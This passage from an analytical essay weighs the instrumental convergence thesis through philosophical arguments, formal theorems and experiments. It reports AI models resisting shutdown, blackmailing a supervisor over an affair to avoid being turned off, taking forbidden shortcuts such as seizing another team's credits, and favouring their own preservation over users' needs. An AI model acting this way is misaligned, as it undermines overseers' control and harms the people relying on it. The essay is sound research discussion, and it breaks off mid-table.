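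This is a good objection to a general prediction about AI agents, but it doesn't apply to Bostrom's example of an AI that wants only digits of pi, because that AI has no second goal to hold it back. Whether real AIs will be so single-minded depends on how people make them, and we can't infer that from instrumental convergence.

The word "power" can also make the thesis look stronger than it is. If "power" just means being able to pursue your ends effectively with no downside, it is useful by definition. Gallow points out that birthday candles with no downside are useful in the same sense, yet nobody expects superintelligent robots to carry them around. What counts as power also depends on the agent's ends, so an AI could gain some without taking any from us.

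### What it means to promote a goal

Sharadin objects even to the claim that extreme resources would serve almost any goal. Whether they would depends on what it takes for an action to "promote" a goal. Philosophers have given two main kinds of answer, and Sharadin argues that neither supports the claim. One answer is that the action makes the world match the goal more closely, but extra resources don't do that by themselves unless the goal is partly about having them. The more natural answer is that the action makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but more likely than what? The obvious comparison is with doing nothing. But suppose someone will get a job as long as they do nothing at all. Then doing nothing promotes their goal, although it can't be more likely to succeed than doing nothing. Sharadin's solution is to name the alternative every time. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal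 G when

$$P(G\mid A)>P(G\mid B)$$

Sharadin illustrates the difference this makes with a man called Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he eats people than if he eats poison. So he has a reason to eat people rather than poison, but this matters only if he has to choose between the two. In the same way, almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none, but that needn't worry us if the AI can easily get a moderate amount. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources would be more dangerous, but Sharadin says that many goals provide no such reason. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is no more likely to succeed with a million dollars than with one.

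Bostrom anticipated something like this in a footnote. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check that it had made 32, and then to check again. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the agent would continue if it had nothing better to do and using the resources had no downside. On Sharadin's own definition, something that raises the chance of success from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent promotes the goal. Sharadin is therefore too quick to say that modest goals give no reason to seek extreme resources. But the reason is extremely weak, and Bostrom's agent acts on it only because he assumes that doing so has no relevant downside.

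A goal with no natural end, such as calculating pi, gives an agent a stronger reason to acquire resources. Sharadin still distinguishes having extreme resources from trying to acquire them. Trying is harder than settling for less, and failure could leave the agent worse off than a modest attempt would have. Bostrom partly agrees. He says agents without cheap technology, or with rivals of similar strength, may not find expansion worthwhile, and he makes his boldest claims about a superintelligence with no serious opposition.

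### The reply that no counting is involved

Defenders of instrumental convergence say that it rests on different premises from the counting argument for scheming, and they are clearly right when we already know the AI's goal.

1. The AI wants G.
2. In its situation, some means M would serve G better than anything else it could do, once it has allowed for the costs.
3. The AI can see this, and it acts on what it sees.
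4. So the AI will pursue M.

We reason this way when we expect somebody who wants to catch a train to leave for the station. We don't count the things they might have wanted, assume that those things were equally likely, or need a theory about how they came to want to catch the train. The argument can still fail, for example because M would set back the AI's other goals too much, but that would be a mistake about this particular AI, and the indifference and overfitting objections still wouldn't apply.

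A commenter on Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 post about language models that avoid shutdown, wrote that if you give an AI a goal that is harder to achieve when it is switched off, "of course the AI doesn't want to be shut down". The commenter thought anything else would be very surprising, because an AI that didn't pursue useful subgoals would do badly at almost any long task. That is a good reason to expect AIs to pursue subgoals in general, but a weaker reason to expect the worrying ones, since an AI can be very good at breaking a project into steps without ever needing to interfere with its off switch.

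The counting argument for scheming depends on instrumental convergence. In Carlsmith's example, a model that wants staples collects gold coins in training only as a way to gain power later. Without that reasoning, it would ignore the coins and earn a low reward, and gradient descent would change it. Instrumental convergence allows many different goals to lead to good behaviour in training. Without it, only the few goals closely connected with coins would be left to count.

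Someone can reject the step from "more schemers" to "probably a schemer" and still accept instrumental convergence, because convergence comes earlier in the argument. But doubts about convergence do affect the count. An AI that only wants a stick of gum right now has no use for power next year, and an AI that dislikes deceiving people more than it likes staples won't find scheming worthwhile, so neither counts as a schemer. The count also needs the claim about pursuit. Power must be useful to the model, and the model must also conclude that pretending is a good way to get it, which Carlsmith's second step includes as a condition.

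### When "a wide range of goals" becomes a count

The argument about the train works because we know what the person wants. Bostrom wanted to predict something about a superintelligence even if "we know virtually nothing" about its final goals. For that, we have to combine what an AI would do with each goal and how likely it is to have that goal:

$$P(M)=\sum_{g}P(g)\,P(M\mid g)$$

Here P(M) is the probability that the AI pursues the means M, P(g) is the probability that it has the goal g, and P(M | g) is the probability that an AI with that goal would pursue M. Practical reasoning about means informs only our estimate of P(M | g).

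If an AI would certainly pursue M whatever its goal, we wouldn't need to know P(g), because the sum would come to one however we spread the probability. Similarly, in Bertrand's problem, it wouldn't matter how we chose a chord at random if every chord were longer than a side of the triangle. The reply is strongest when every goal makes M certain, and Bostrom's argument for self-preservation comes fairly close to this. He gives a reason to survive that applies to any goal that extends some way into the future, as long as the agent could still do something for it later. He doesn't count how many goals favour survival, and we can check whether a particular goal meets his conditions without counting any others.

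The chance that an AI will resist shutdown depends on how often training produces the goals that are exceptions to instrumental convergence. If 999 of 1,000 possible goals would lead an AI to resist, and training were equally likely to produce each goal, the chance of resistance would be 99.9 per cent. If training produced the one exception half the time, the chance would be 50 per cent, even though 999 goals out of 1,000 is a wide range. There is some reason to expect training to favour the exceptions, because developers train their models to follow instructions and would try to correct a model that resisted them. How well this works is the same question that the default-goal premise raises.

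Sharadin finds the same gap. Even if open-ended goals such as calculating pi give an AI a strong reason to acquire extreme resources, Bostrom would have to say what proportion of superintelligent agents have such goals to reach a conclusion about those agents in general. He could argue that open-ended goals make up most of the space of possible goals, but Sharadin finds this implausible and says that Bostrom never defends it. A defender could also avoid counting and argue that companies will want AIs to work on long projects with no fixed end. That would be a claim about what people will build, which evidence about the industry could support or refute.

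The commenter on the Google DeepMind post first said that an AI with a given goal would naturally avoid shutdown. The commenter then moved to a claim about many goals, imagining an AI that received a different goal each time somebody used it and saying that convergent means would "almost always" be the best way to achieve these goals. If "almost always" refers to the tasks that people give AIs, we could check the claim against a sample of them. If it refers to all the goals an AI could have, the claim needs a measure over those goals. Gallow supplies one by drawing desires at random, and Turner's theorems use another, which counts reward functions.

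### Experiments with shutdown

Researchers have tested the argument for a fixed goal by giving language models a task and observing how they pursue it. In the best-known shutdown test, which Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research asked thirteen models to solve maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

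Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He is more interested in what happened when the instructions told them to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when the instructions said to comply even if this interfered with the task. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent only when they said the shutdown should take priority over all other instructions.

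Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind think the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. They built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted the model as complying if it immediately asked for the next problem and so let itself be shut down.

| What the model was told | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
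| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

The 7 per cent figure overstates how defiant the model was, because the researchers counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in its answers early. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown either, in 500 runs each. Palisade's own clarifications worked less well, even when the Google DeepMind researchers tried them in their version of the test. The Google DeepMind researchers took this as further evidence that behaviour in this set-up depends heavily on the wording.

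This explanation is largely compatible with instrumental convergence. If unclear instructions left the model trying to finish the maths, avoiding shutdown was a means to that end, as instrumental convergence predicts for a fixed goal. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers called this "narrow" instrumental convergence. The researcher saw no extra evidence for the "general" kind, a tendency acquired in training to preserve itself whatever the task. The commenter replied that the worry had always been about the narrow kind, because an AI could work out afresh in every task that survival would help.

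The commenter seems right about what the thesis means. But the researcher made a good practical point that if a model's goals come from its instructions, people can write instructions that put shutdown first. The commenter thought nobody could list every harmful means in advance, while the researcher hoped a general rule against doing anything the model's creators would disapprove of might be enough.

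A more serious rival explanation is that the model didn't believe the shutdown was real. In the version where the model was warned and told to comply, 89 per cent of the failures involved it considering whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room in which a voice says taking the key will end the game. Most players would assume the voice was part of the puzzle. A model that thinks this way is still pursuing a goal, but its behaviour doesn't tell us much about what it would do if it believed the threat.

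### Useful shortcuts at work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to avoid these problems by using ordinary office work. Ten models each did seven tasks on a simulated computer, such as keeping an online service running on a short budget or finishing an analysis before the machine shut down. Every task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits without approval or tampering with the shutdown controls. Each model attempted eight versions of each task three times. The models took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent.

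The versions of the task were designed to show why models took the shortcut. The rules allowed the shortcut in two versions, but it was useful in only one, and models took it 7.6 percentage points less often when it was useless. In another version the official procedure couldn't succeed, and models took the forbidden shortcut in 37 of 210 runs, compared with 4 of 210 in the ordinary version. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. So the models responded to whether the shortcut would help them finish, as the argument for a fixed goal predicts, and not to how urgent the task sounded.

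But in most of the runs where the official procedure was blocked, the models let the task fail. When the online service was still 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5, with the same task and opportunity, reported the shortfall and stopped. This is a small-scale version of Thorstad's bank robbery example. Both models could identify a means to the goal, but they differed in what else they took into account. In some of the other failed runs, the model may simply have lacked the skill to get round the controls.

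Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut, while two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues add that such evidence can help explain why a model used a particular means in a task, but doesn't by itself show that different final goals converge on the same means.

### Survival without an assigned task

Thorstad describes a 2025 experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. The model Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could work out that a supervisor was having an affair and was going to shut it down at five o'clock. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The researchers tested 16 models in scenarios like this.

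*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such studies, treats the results as weak evidence of self-preservation. Some models reasoned from the company's interests rather than their own survival. The scenario also gave the model no way to protect its goal except a harmful act, so the models may have been solving the immediate problem. A reader of the Google DeepMind post pointed out that models in the study seemed to resist shutdown even when nobody had given them a specific goal. If so, the argument from an assigned goal can't explain the resistance. The models may have acquired goals in training, or they may have been imitating the many characters in human writing who don't want to die.

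Changing only the model's role is one way to separate these possibilities. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model advises on whether a new system should replace an old one. The model is sometimes told that it is the old system and sometimes that it is the new one. If its only goal is to get the work done, it should give the same advice in both roles. If it recommends keeping the old system only when told that it is that system, it is biased towards itself, and the goal of getting the work done can't explain the bias. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than 2 per cent better, a difference small enough to make biased advice easy to justify.

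*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models in 142 scenarios. In each scenario, a simulated user let a model make a decision about itself, such as one about its replacement or retraining. The models put their own preservation ahead of what the user needed in 26.4 per cent of the runs, and some promised to take a step they never took. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models come from the same company, so a high rate in one model doesn't mean its successors will have one.

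### Whether more training strengthens the tendency

The commenter on the Google DeepMind post expected convergent reasoning to grow stronger as companies use more reinforcement learning on long tasks. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) examined how this reasoning changed during the training of one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. They gave 16 saved versions of the model the same 76 prompts on subjects such as shutdown and deception, and had another model judge whether the answers contained convergent reasoning.

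The rate was 25.0 per cent after the model had learned from example answers. It rose to 38.2 per cent after training on preferences between answers and to 46.1 per cent early in reinforcement learning, before falling to 11.8 per cent by the end. So reinforcement learning doesn't always make such reasoning more common. But the rewards came from problems with answers that a program could check, which are very different from long real-world projects, and the model only had to write answers rather than act on them. The exact figures are also doubtful, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of the answers at the peak, though on 88 per cent at the end.

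### From a few goals to most goals

These experiments support a modest form of the argument for a fixed goal. Models sometimes use a forbidden means because it would help with their task, and they do so more often when nothing else would work. But the researchers chose tasks that people might want done, such as solving maths problems or keeping a service running, rather than drawing them at random from all possible goals or from the goals that training might produce by accident. A rate of 5 or 26 per cent is a share of runs in particular scenarios, and we can't infer from it what share of goals would lead a model to use forbidden means.

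To learn about "most goals", researchers would have to vary a model's goal while keeping the model the same, and say how they chose the goals. A reader of the Google DeepMind post suggested starting by giving a model a goal through further training instead of instruction, then testing whether it resisted shutdown. One of the researchers expected it to resist more strongly. This experiment would provide better evidence about an AI's own goals, but the researchers would still have to decide which goals to instil.

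## What follows if an AI's desires are drawn at random

Gallow supposes that we know nothing about what a superintelligent agent wants. He chooses a measure over all possible desires and treats the agent's desires as a random draw. Belrose, Pope and Turner reject this kind of assumption, but Gallow grants it and finds that the case for catastrophe being likely would still be weak.

### Worlds and desires

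Gallow starts with a list of worlds, all the ways things might turn out as far as the agent knows. A function D gives each world a number, with higher numbers for worlds that would satisfy the agent more. Any assignment of numbers counts as a possible set of desires, so the agent might want digits of pi or want to put the Nike symbol on the moon.

The agent is usually unsure what its acts will lead to. If P_A(W) is the probability of world W given that the agent does A, then the expected utility of A is

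$$EU(A)=\sum_{W}P_A(W)\,D(W)$$

A rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. Since we don't know what the agent wants, we don't know D(W), the number for how strongly it desires each world W. Gallow puts three conditions on our probabilities for these numbers.

- Equal means: our expectation of D(W) is the same number, μ, for every world.
- Symmetry: D(W) is as likely to be above μ by any given amount as to be below μ by that amount.
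- Independence: learning how much the agent likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

For most of his results, he also assumes that no two acts could lead to the same world. He calls this a "grand world" decision, because the description of each world includes what the agent did. The agent can then care about how it gets something as well as what it gets. For example, an agent that loves calculating pi might prefer not to stop to turn human beings into computers.

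### Two acts and three acts

Whenever two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour each. For example, an AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to develop advanced technology first, because that would delay the milk. Gallow doesn't count such cases against instrumental convergence, because it is a claim about what is likely.

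His Proposition 3 is about likelihood. In any one-off decision, for any two acts,

$$P\big(EU(A)>EU(B)\big)=P\big(EU(B)>EU(A)\big)$$

Any desires that favour A have an equally likely counterpart that favours B. We get the counterpart by reflecting each number around μ, so that a world 5 points above μ moves to 5 points below it. So if the agent can only exterminate humanity or take up gardening, it is equally likely to choose either.

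With three or more acts, the odds can differ. Suppose that the unknown numbers all follow the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The spread of our probabilities for an act's expected utility is then proportional to what Gallow calls its magnitude:

$$\lVert P_A\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_{W}P_A(W)^2}$$

An act that is certain to lead to one world has a magnitude of 1. An act that might lead to many worlds has a lower magnitude, because its expected utility is an average of many unknown utilities, and the high ones tend to offset the low ones. According to Proposition 4, the greater an act's magnitude, the more likely it is to be the best available.

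For example, one act might lead to a single world for certain, another to either of two equally likely worlds, and a third to any of four. An act is best if it has a lead over both of the others in expected utility. If these two leads were unrelated, the probability would be ½ × ½ = ¼. But both leads tend to be large when the act itself is very attractive, so they are correlated. For independent normal variables, the probability is

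$$P(\text{best})=\frac14+\frac{\arcsin r}{2\pi}$$

where r is the correlation between the two leads.

| Worlds the act might lead to | Magnitude | r | Chance of being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.73 | 38% |
| Two | 0.71 | 0.47 | 33% |
| Four | 0.5 | 0.26 | 29% |

These are the same percentages as in Gallow's illustration. They are consistent with Proposition 3 because the certain act beats each of its rivals only half the time. By the same symmetry, it also has a 38 per cent chance of being the worst of the three. It does well more often only because our probabilities for it are more spread out.

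Proposition 5 sets a minimum. In a grand-world decision with *n* acts, each act has at least this chance of being chosen:

$$P(A\text{ is chosen})\ge\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

That is 25 per cent with three acts and 12.5 per cent with four. Proposition 3 also implies that no act has more than an even chance of being best, because an act can't be best more often than it beats any one rival. On these assumptions, we could never confidently predict a single act in a one-off decision, whether the act was dangerous or harmless.

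### Keeping choices and keeping desires

Gallow finds stronger tendencies in agents that make one choice after another, as real agents do. He considers two kinds of agent. A resolute agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do later and takes that into account now. Both kinds tend to favour choices that allow more choices later.

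Suppose somebody offers the agent a different prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. If there are five prizes and each is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent has a one in five chance of taking the first prize and a four in five chance of waiting. With a hundred prizes, the chance of waiting is 99 per cent. The agent is still equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans, but nearly all the plans begin with waiting.

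A similar calculation supports goal preservation, one item on Bostrom's list. Suppose the agent can keep its present desires and choose between *a* and *b* tomorrow, or change its desires today so that it will certainly choose *a*. It might keep its desires and get *a*, keep them and get *b*, or change them and get *a*. If each of these three outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent has a two in three chance of keeping its desires. Gallow thinks the same reasoning should apply to many other decisions, though not all.

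Southan, Ward and Semler object to goal preservation on the grounds that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. This seems to be a good objection to the claim that losing a goal is always irrational. It has less force against Gallow's example, where the agent still has its old desires when it decides whether to change them, and uses those desires to compare the results.

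### Survival, resources and extinction

Gallow finds that agents with random desires have no general tendency to pursue survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources. An agent that makes itself cleverer may leave more to chance, since it can't yet know what it will choose afterwards. A very disruptive agent may also make the future harder to predict by staying alive.

An agent can favour the chance of more choices without favouring its own survival. Gallow's example is an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If it lives, it faces the same choice again. With at most five rounds, the agent can take the safe option in any one of them or play in all of them, which makes six plans. Five of these begin with pulling the trigger, so a resolute agent that was equally likely to choose any plan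 would play the first round with probability 5/6. The example is artificial, because the safe option ends the agent's choices, whereas staying alive usually brings more.

Gallow is just as cautious about predicting human extinction. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to eliminate them could depend on how they fought back, which would be hard to predict. People might threaten the agent's future choices, but they also give it more decisions to make. And even if extermination were more likely than some alternatives, it might still be unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

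Gallow concludes that instrumental convergence contains "some grains of truth" but is "mostly false". For most of the means on Bostrom's list, he argues, there are decisions in which an agent with random desires is no more likely than not to pursue them. This conclusion seems too strong. Bostrom claimed only that such means would help in "a wide range of situations", which allows for exceptions. Gallow can't say how common the exceptions are, because he knows of no natural way to spread probability over all the decisions an agent might face. His claim that random desires alone don't make catastrophe the default is better supported. Anyone who thinks they do must also describe the choices the agent will have.

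### Leaving the act out of the description

Some of these results change if the worlds don't include what the agent did. Gallow calls these "small world" decisions. Suppose an agent can take prize *x*, take prize *y*, or toss a coin for them. If the agent cares only about which prize it gets, the toss can't be better than both other acts, because the average of the two prizes' values can't exceed the larger one.

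In the grand-world version, winning *x* on a toss is a different world from taking *x* directly, and the agent may like one much more than the other. If desires are independent and normally distributed, the toss has about a 30 per cent chance of being the best act, by the formula above. Describing the worlds in more detail therefore raises the probability from zero to about 30 per cent, although the prizes and the coin are the same.

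Gallow prefers the grand-world version because real agents may care about how they get things, which we shouldn't rule out. But combined with independence, this assumption becomes extreme, because an agent's loving *x* when it takes it is no evidence about whether it would like *x* when it wins it. An agent with an ordinary goal, such as making paperclips, would want much the same result however it came about. Such agents are possible in Gallow's model, but they are a vanishingly small share of the agents it would produce.

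### Similar worlds and similar desires

Several readers objected to the independence assumption when Gallow posted the 2023 version of his paper, *Instrumental Convergence? [Draft]*. They expected an agent's desires for two worlds to be similar in strength when the worlds share features. Such similarity makes a large difference to whether random agents seek power.

Suppose an agent will turn a dial one notch left or right, or ten notches if it first builds a lever. Its four possible plans leave the dial at −10, −1, +1 or +10. If the agent's desires for the four positions are independent draws from one distribution, each plan has a one in four chance of being best, so the agent builds the lever half the time. If the agent instead wants the dial as far as possible in one direction, with either direction equally likely, it will always build the lever.

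Gallow's first two conditions still hold in this second case. For any two plans, an agent is also equally likely to prefer either one: an agent that likes the right prefers +10 to +1, and an agent that likes the left prefers +1 to +10. Yet every agent begins by gaining more control over the dial. The difference from the first case comes entirely from dropping independence. A different pattern of desires would have the opposite effect. An agent that still liked one side and disliked the other, but cared ten times as much about the positions one notch from the centre as about the distant ones, would never build the lever.

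Jeremy Gillen made much the same point in an exchange collected in *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*. He compared a plan of a million small changes to the world with a plan that improves technology first and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Gillen accepted that random desires favour neither plan over the other. But he said the question is whether the best plan will usually begin with improving technology, which could be true even if random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two plans. He suggested drawing desires from a distribution that makes similar worlds similarly attractive, and thought most agents would then start by gaining technology and resources.

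Gallow had already told Gillen that, in such a case, more plans may begin with gaining power, but those plans may also leave more to chance. Gallow had "no idea" which tendency would be stronger. Gillen's later version was meant to remove both tendencies by fixing the number of available actions and making their effects certain, so that technology's only advantage was that it allowed larger changes. This is a strong objection to using Proposition 3 as evidence against power-seeking, though Gillen did not calculate how often the agents in his model would improve technology.

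Gallow defended his distribution as the most natural one he could find, and asked defenders of instrumental convergence to specify another if they had one in mind. That is a fair request, since they claim to know what agents with unknown desires will probably do. But more than one distribution can seem natural, as with Bertrand's chords, so naturalness doesn't settle which is right. Another commenter on the draft thought that "most goals" was arbitrary at best, and that the only measure with a good claim to be the right one was the distribution of goals that training actually produces. On that view, Gallow and Gillen both use distributions that may have little to do with real AIs.

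### Tarsney's defence of power

In Tarsney's model, agents make choices and meet with chance events until they reach one of a fixed list of final outcomes, and each agent gives every outcome a utility between 0 and 1. Tarsney calls a means convergent only if agents favour it under every probability distribution over these utilities that meets three conditions. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, so that swapping the utilities of two outcomes never makes a set of utilities more or less likely. (Turner's theorems also rely on such swaps.) It must give every region of possible utilities a nonzero probability, and it must make it almost certain that the agent cares about some outcomes more than others. The utilities of different outcomes don't have to be independent.

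He defines power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is an assignment of probabilities to the outcomes. One position can offer a wider range than another in several senses, and he proves a result for each.

| How the more powerful position compares | How random agents choose |
|---|---|
| It offers all the same lotteries and some others | More than half choose it |
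| It extends the range in every direction | Almost all choose it |
| It offers all the same lotteries and others, once we swap some outcomes | At least half choose it |
| It extends the range in every direction, once we swap some outcomes | More than half choose it |

Suppose there are three outcomes. In a weak position, the agent faces each with probability 1/3. In a stronger one, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which lowers the other two to 1/4 each. Every agent that isn't indifferent prefers the stronger position, because it can make an outcome it likes more probable. This argument doesn't require counting goals or the condition about swapping, so the indifference objection doesn't apply. The same is true of the first row, since an agent with extra options can always ignore them.

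The last two rows do depend on treating outcomes alike. In Tarsney's example, an agent can either choose between two outcomes itself or let a coin decide between two others. It will let the coin decide if it likes both of the coin's outcomes more than the other two. But if the utilities are independent and normal, as in the earlier examples, the agent has about a 70 per cent chance of choosing for itself.

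Tarsney thinks these results partly vindicate Bostrom on survival. A dead agent can no longer affect anything, and a living one could roughly reproduce that result by doing nothing, so survival adds options without removing any. Free information also never removes an option, because the agent can ignore it. The case for resources is weaker, since it assumes resources help with every end. If a more powerful position extends an agent's options in every direction, any agent with preferences would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

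Tarsney admits that real choices rarely fit the first two rows, because most acts close off something. The disagreement with Gallow over worlds also matters here, because if each outcome included the act that led to it, two positions would have no outcomes in common, and neither could offer everything the other did. Tarsney accepts that agents intrinsically averse to seeking power would be exceptions to his strongest result. He suggests that an unknown agent is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so agents might still favour power overall. That seems right if the attraction and aversion are equally strong, but the stronger they are, the closer the odds that an agent favours power come to even.

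### When unknown goals give no prediction

Tarsney also proves a limit on his own approach. Suppose there are four equally likely outcomes, and the agent can have one of two powers. One lets it rule out an outcome, which leaves each of the others with probability 1/3. The other lets it raise an outcome to probability 1/2, which leaves each of the others with 1/6.

| | Ruling out one outcome | Raising one outcome |
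|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes every outcome but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The entries are expected utilities, with 1 for an outcome the agent likes and 0 for any other. An easy-to-please agent, which likes three of the four outcomes, wants to rule out the fourth, while a hard-to-please agent, which likes only one, wants to make that one more likely. Either kind of agent could single out any of the four outcomes, so treating the outcomes alike doesn't tell us which power most agents would want. That depends on how common each kind of agent is. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can avoid this problem. This makes the indifference objection precise, because even perfect impartiality between outcomes leaves some questions about "most goals" unanswered.

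The problem matters less if an AI has a chance at absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for an agent that cares only about outcomes. Nearly absolute power would be nearly as good, and Tarsney expects it to tempt most such agents unless they already have very good prospects or the downsides are large. If many powerful agents limit each other's power, as people do now, seeking power will often be risky and will rule out other options, such as a quiet private life. Convergence may then be of little use for predicting what an AI will do.

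An agent could have absolute power in this sense without taking anything from us. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that each would get any toppings they asked for, so each has absolute power over the pizza. He thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't give way, but this doesn't establish the much stronger claim that Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

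Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AIs will be random or close to it. He says that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. He is right, but his theorems can't establish that probability for real AIs, because they apply to agents whose goals we know nothing about, and developers know at least what they trained their AI to do.

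## Theorems that count reward functions

Some of Tarsney's results depend on swapping the utilities of different outcomes, a device Alex Turner and his colleagues had used earlier in their theorems about power-seeking. Those theorems are among the best-known attempts to prove that most goals favour power-seeking. They are a good place to test the objections to counting arguments because Turner and his colleagues count goals, rather than putting a probability distribution over an agent's desires as Tarsney and Gallow do. Turner later accepted much of the criticism.

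### States, rewards and policies

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) models the world as a finite list of states. The agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent receives whenever it is there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy would earn more reward over time. The paper uses optimal policies to model highly intelligent agents.

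The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much an agent values later rewards. If γ is 0.5, each step of waiting halves a reward's value. If γ is 0, the agent cares only about the next state. If γ is 1, it cares only about its average reward over an endless future, so the states it passes through only temporarily make no difference. The main result about shutdown applies when γ is 1.

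An agent's power in a state is, roughly, the average over many reward functions of the best it could do from there. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Then an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, an agent that can choose between two states has 2/3, and one that can choose among three has 3/4. Moving to a state with more power isn't always optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first move is best for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour. So it isn't true by definition that optimal agents seek power.

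### A case with three end states

Suppose an agent can shut down or stay on, and staying on lets it settle permanently in either of two other end states, A and B. Rewards are not discounted, so only the end state matters. Take a reward function that gives the three end states different numbers, say 10, 5 and 0. We can arrange these numbers in six ways, and the six resulting reward functions form an orbit.

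| Shutdown | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Shutting down is best for two of the six. The same is true of any other three different numbers, because only their order matters. If staying on leads to *n* further end states, each of the *n* + 1 end states has the highest number equally often, so

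$$\text{share of the orbit for which shutdown is best}=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With nine further end states the share is a tenth, and with 999 it is a thousandth.

The general proof takes each reward function for which shutdown is best and swaps the rewards for shutdown and A, which makes staying on best. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so staying on is best for at least as many reward functions as shutting down. The full theorem covers more complicated choices, provided that the states can be relabelled so that the smaller set of options becomes part of the larger one. Turner and colleagues imagine the members of each orbit voting, and prove that the larger set gets at least as many votes as the smaller one.

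The researchers admit that exact copies may be hard to find in a messy environment. Tarsney thinks theorems with such substantial assumptions give only limited support to Bostrom's claim about a wide range of goals and situations. The condition is easiest to meet for shutdown, which these models often represent as a single state the agent can't leave.

The result also holds for any other single resting place. A robot that could stop anywhere in a room would tend not to stay at the exact centre forever. It might still cross the centre on its way elsewhere, but it can't leave shutdown once it enters, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether.

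A similar effect appears in chess. Chess programs look several moves ahead and score the positions they find. When researchers replaced the scores with random numbers, programs that looked further ahead still consistently beat those that looked less far. They tended to choose moves that left them with more moves later, because a branch with many positions is more likely to contain the highest random score. The scores really were random in this experiment, so counting positions gave the right probabilities.

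### From most reward functions to a probability

Nobody draws an AI's reward function at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their use of "most" weights every member of an orbit equally, and that some members may be more likely in practice. They apply the principle of indifference in their discussion, writing that "in the absence of prior information" we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under the conditions of the theorems. But they add that we do have prior information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

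In his 2024 working paper, Thorstad calls this weakness "designer neutrality". We want to know what will happen given the choices designers will actually make. He argues that the theorems show at most that designers should use some judgement, and that anyone who thinks good reward functions are hard to choose must argue for that separately.

Turner had answered this kind of objection with an analogy in an early post. If you had good formal reasons to think that typing random strings would usually make your computer blow up and kill you, you wouldn't start typing your thesis just because a thesis isn't random. This is a fair argument for caution if the theorem is our only evidence. But someone who had already typed many documents without an explosion would have better evidence than the theorem. Developers have similar experience with the networks they have trained, though it is weaker evidence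 about much more capable networks.

In another post, Turner showed how much the size of the majority depends on what goals can be about. In his example, an agent sees a picture of four black or white pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on its first step, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards changes what it sees. The table compares this move with flipping the second pixel.

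| What a goal can depend on | Share of each orbit for which surviving is at least as good |
|---|---|
| The final picture | At least 16 in 17 |
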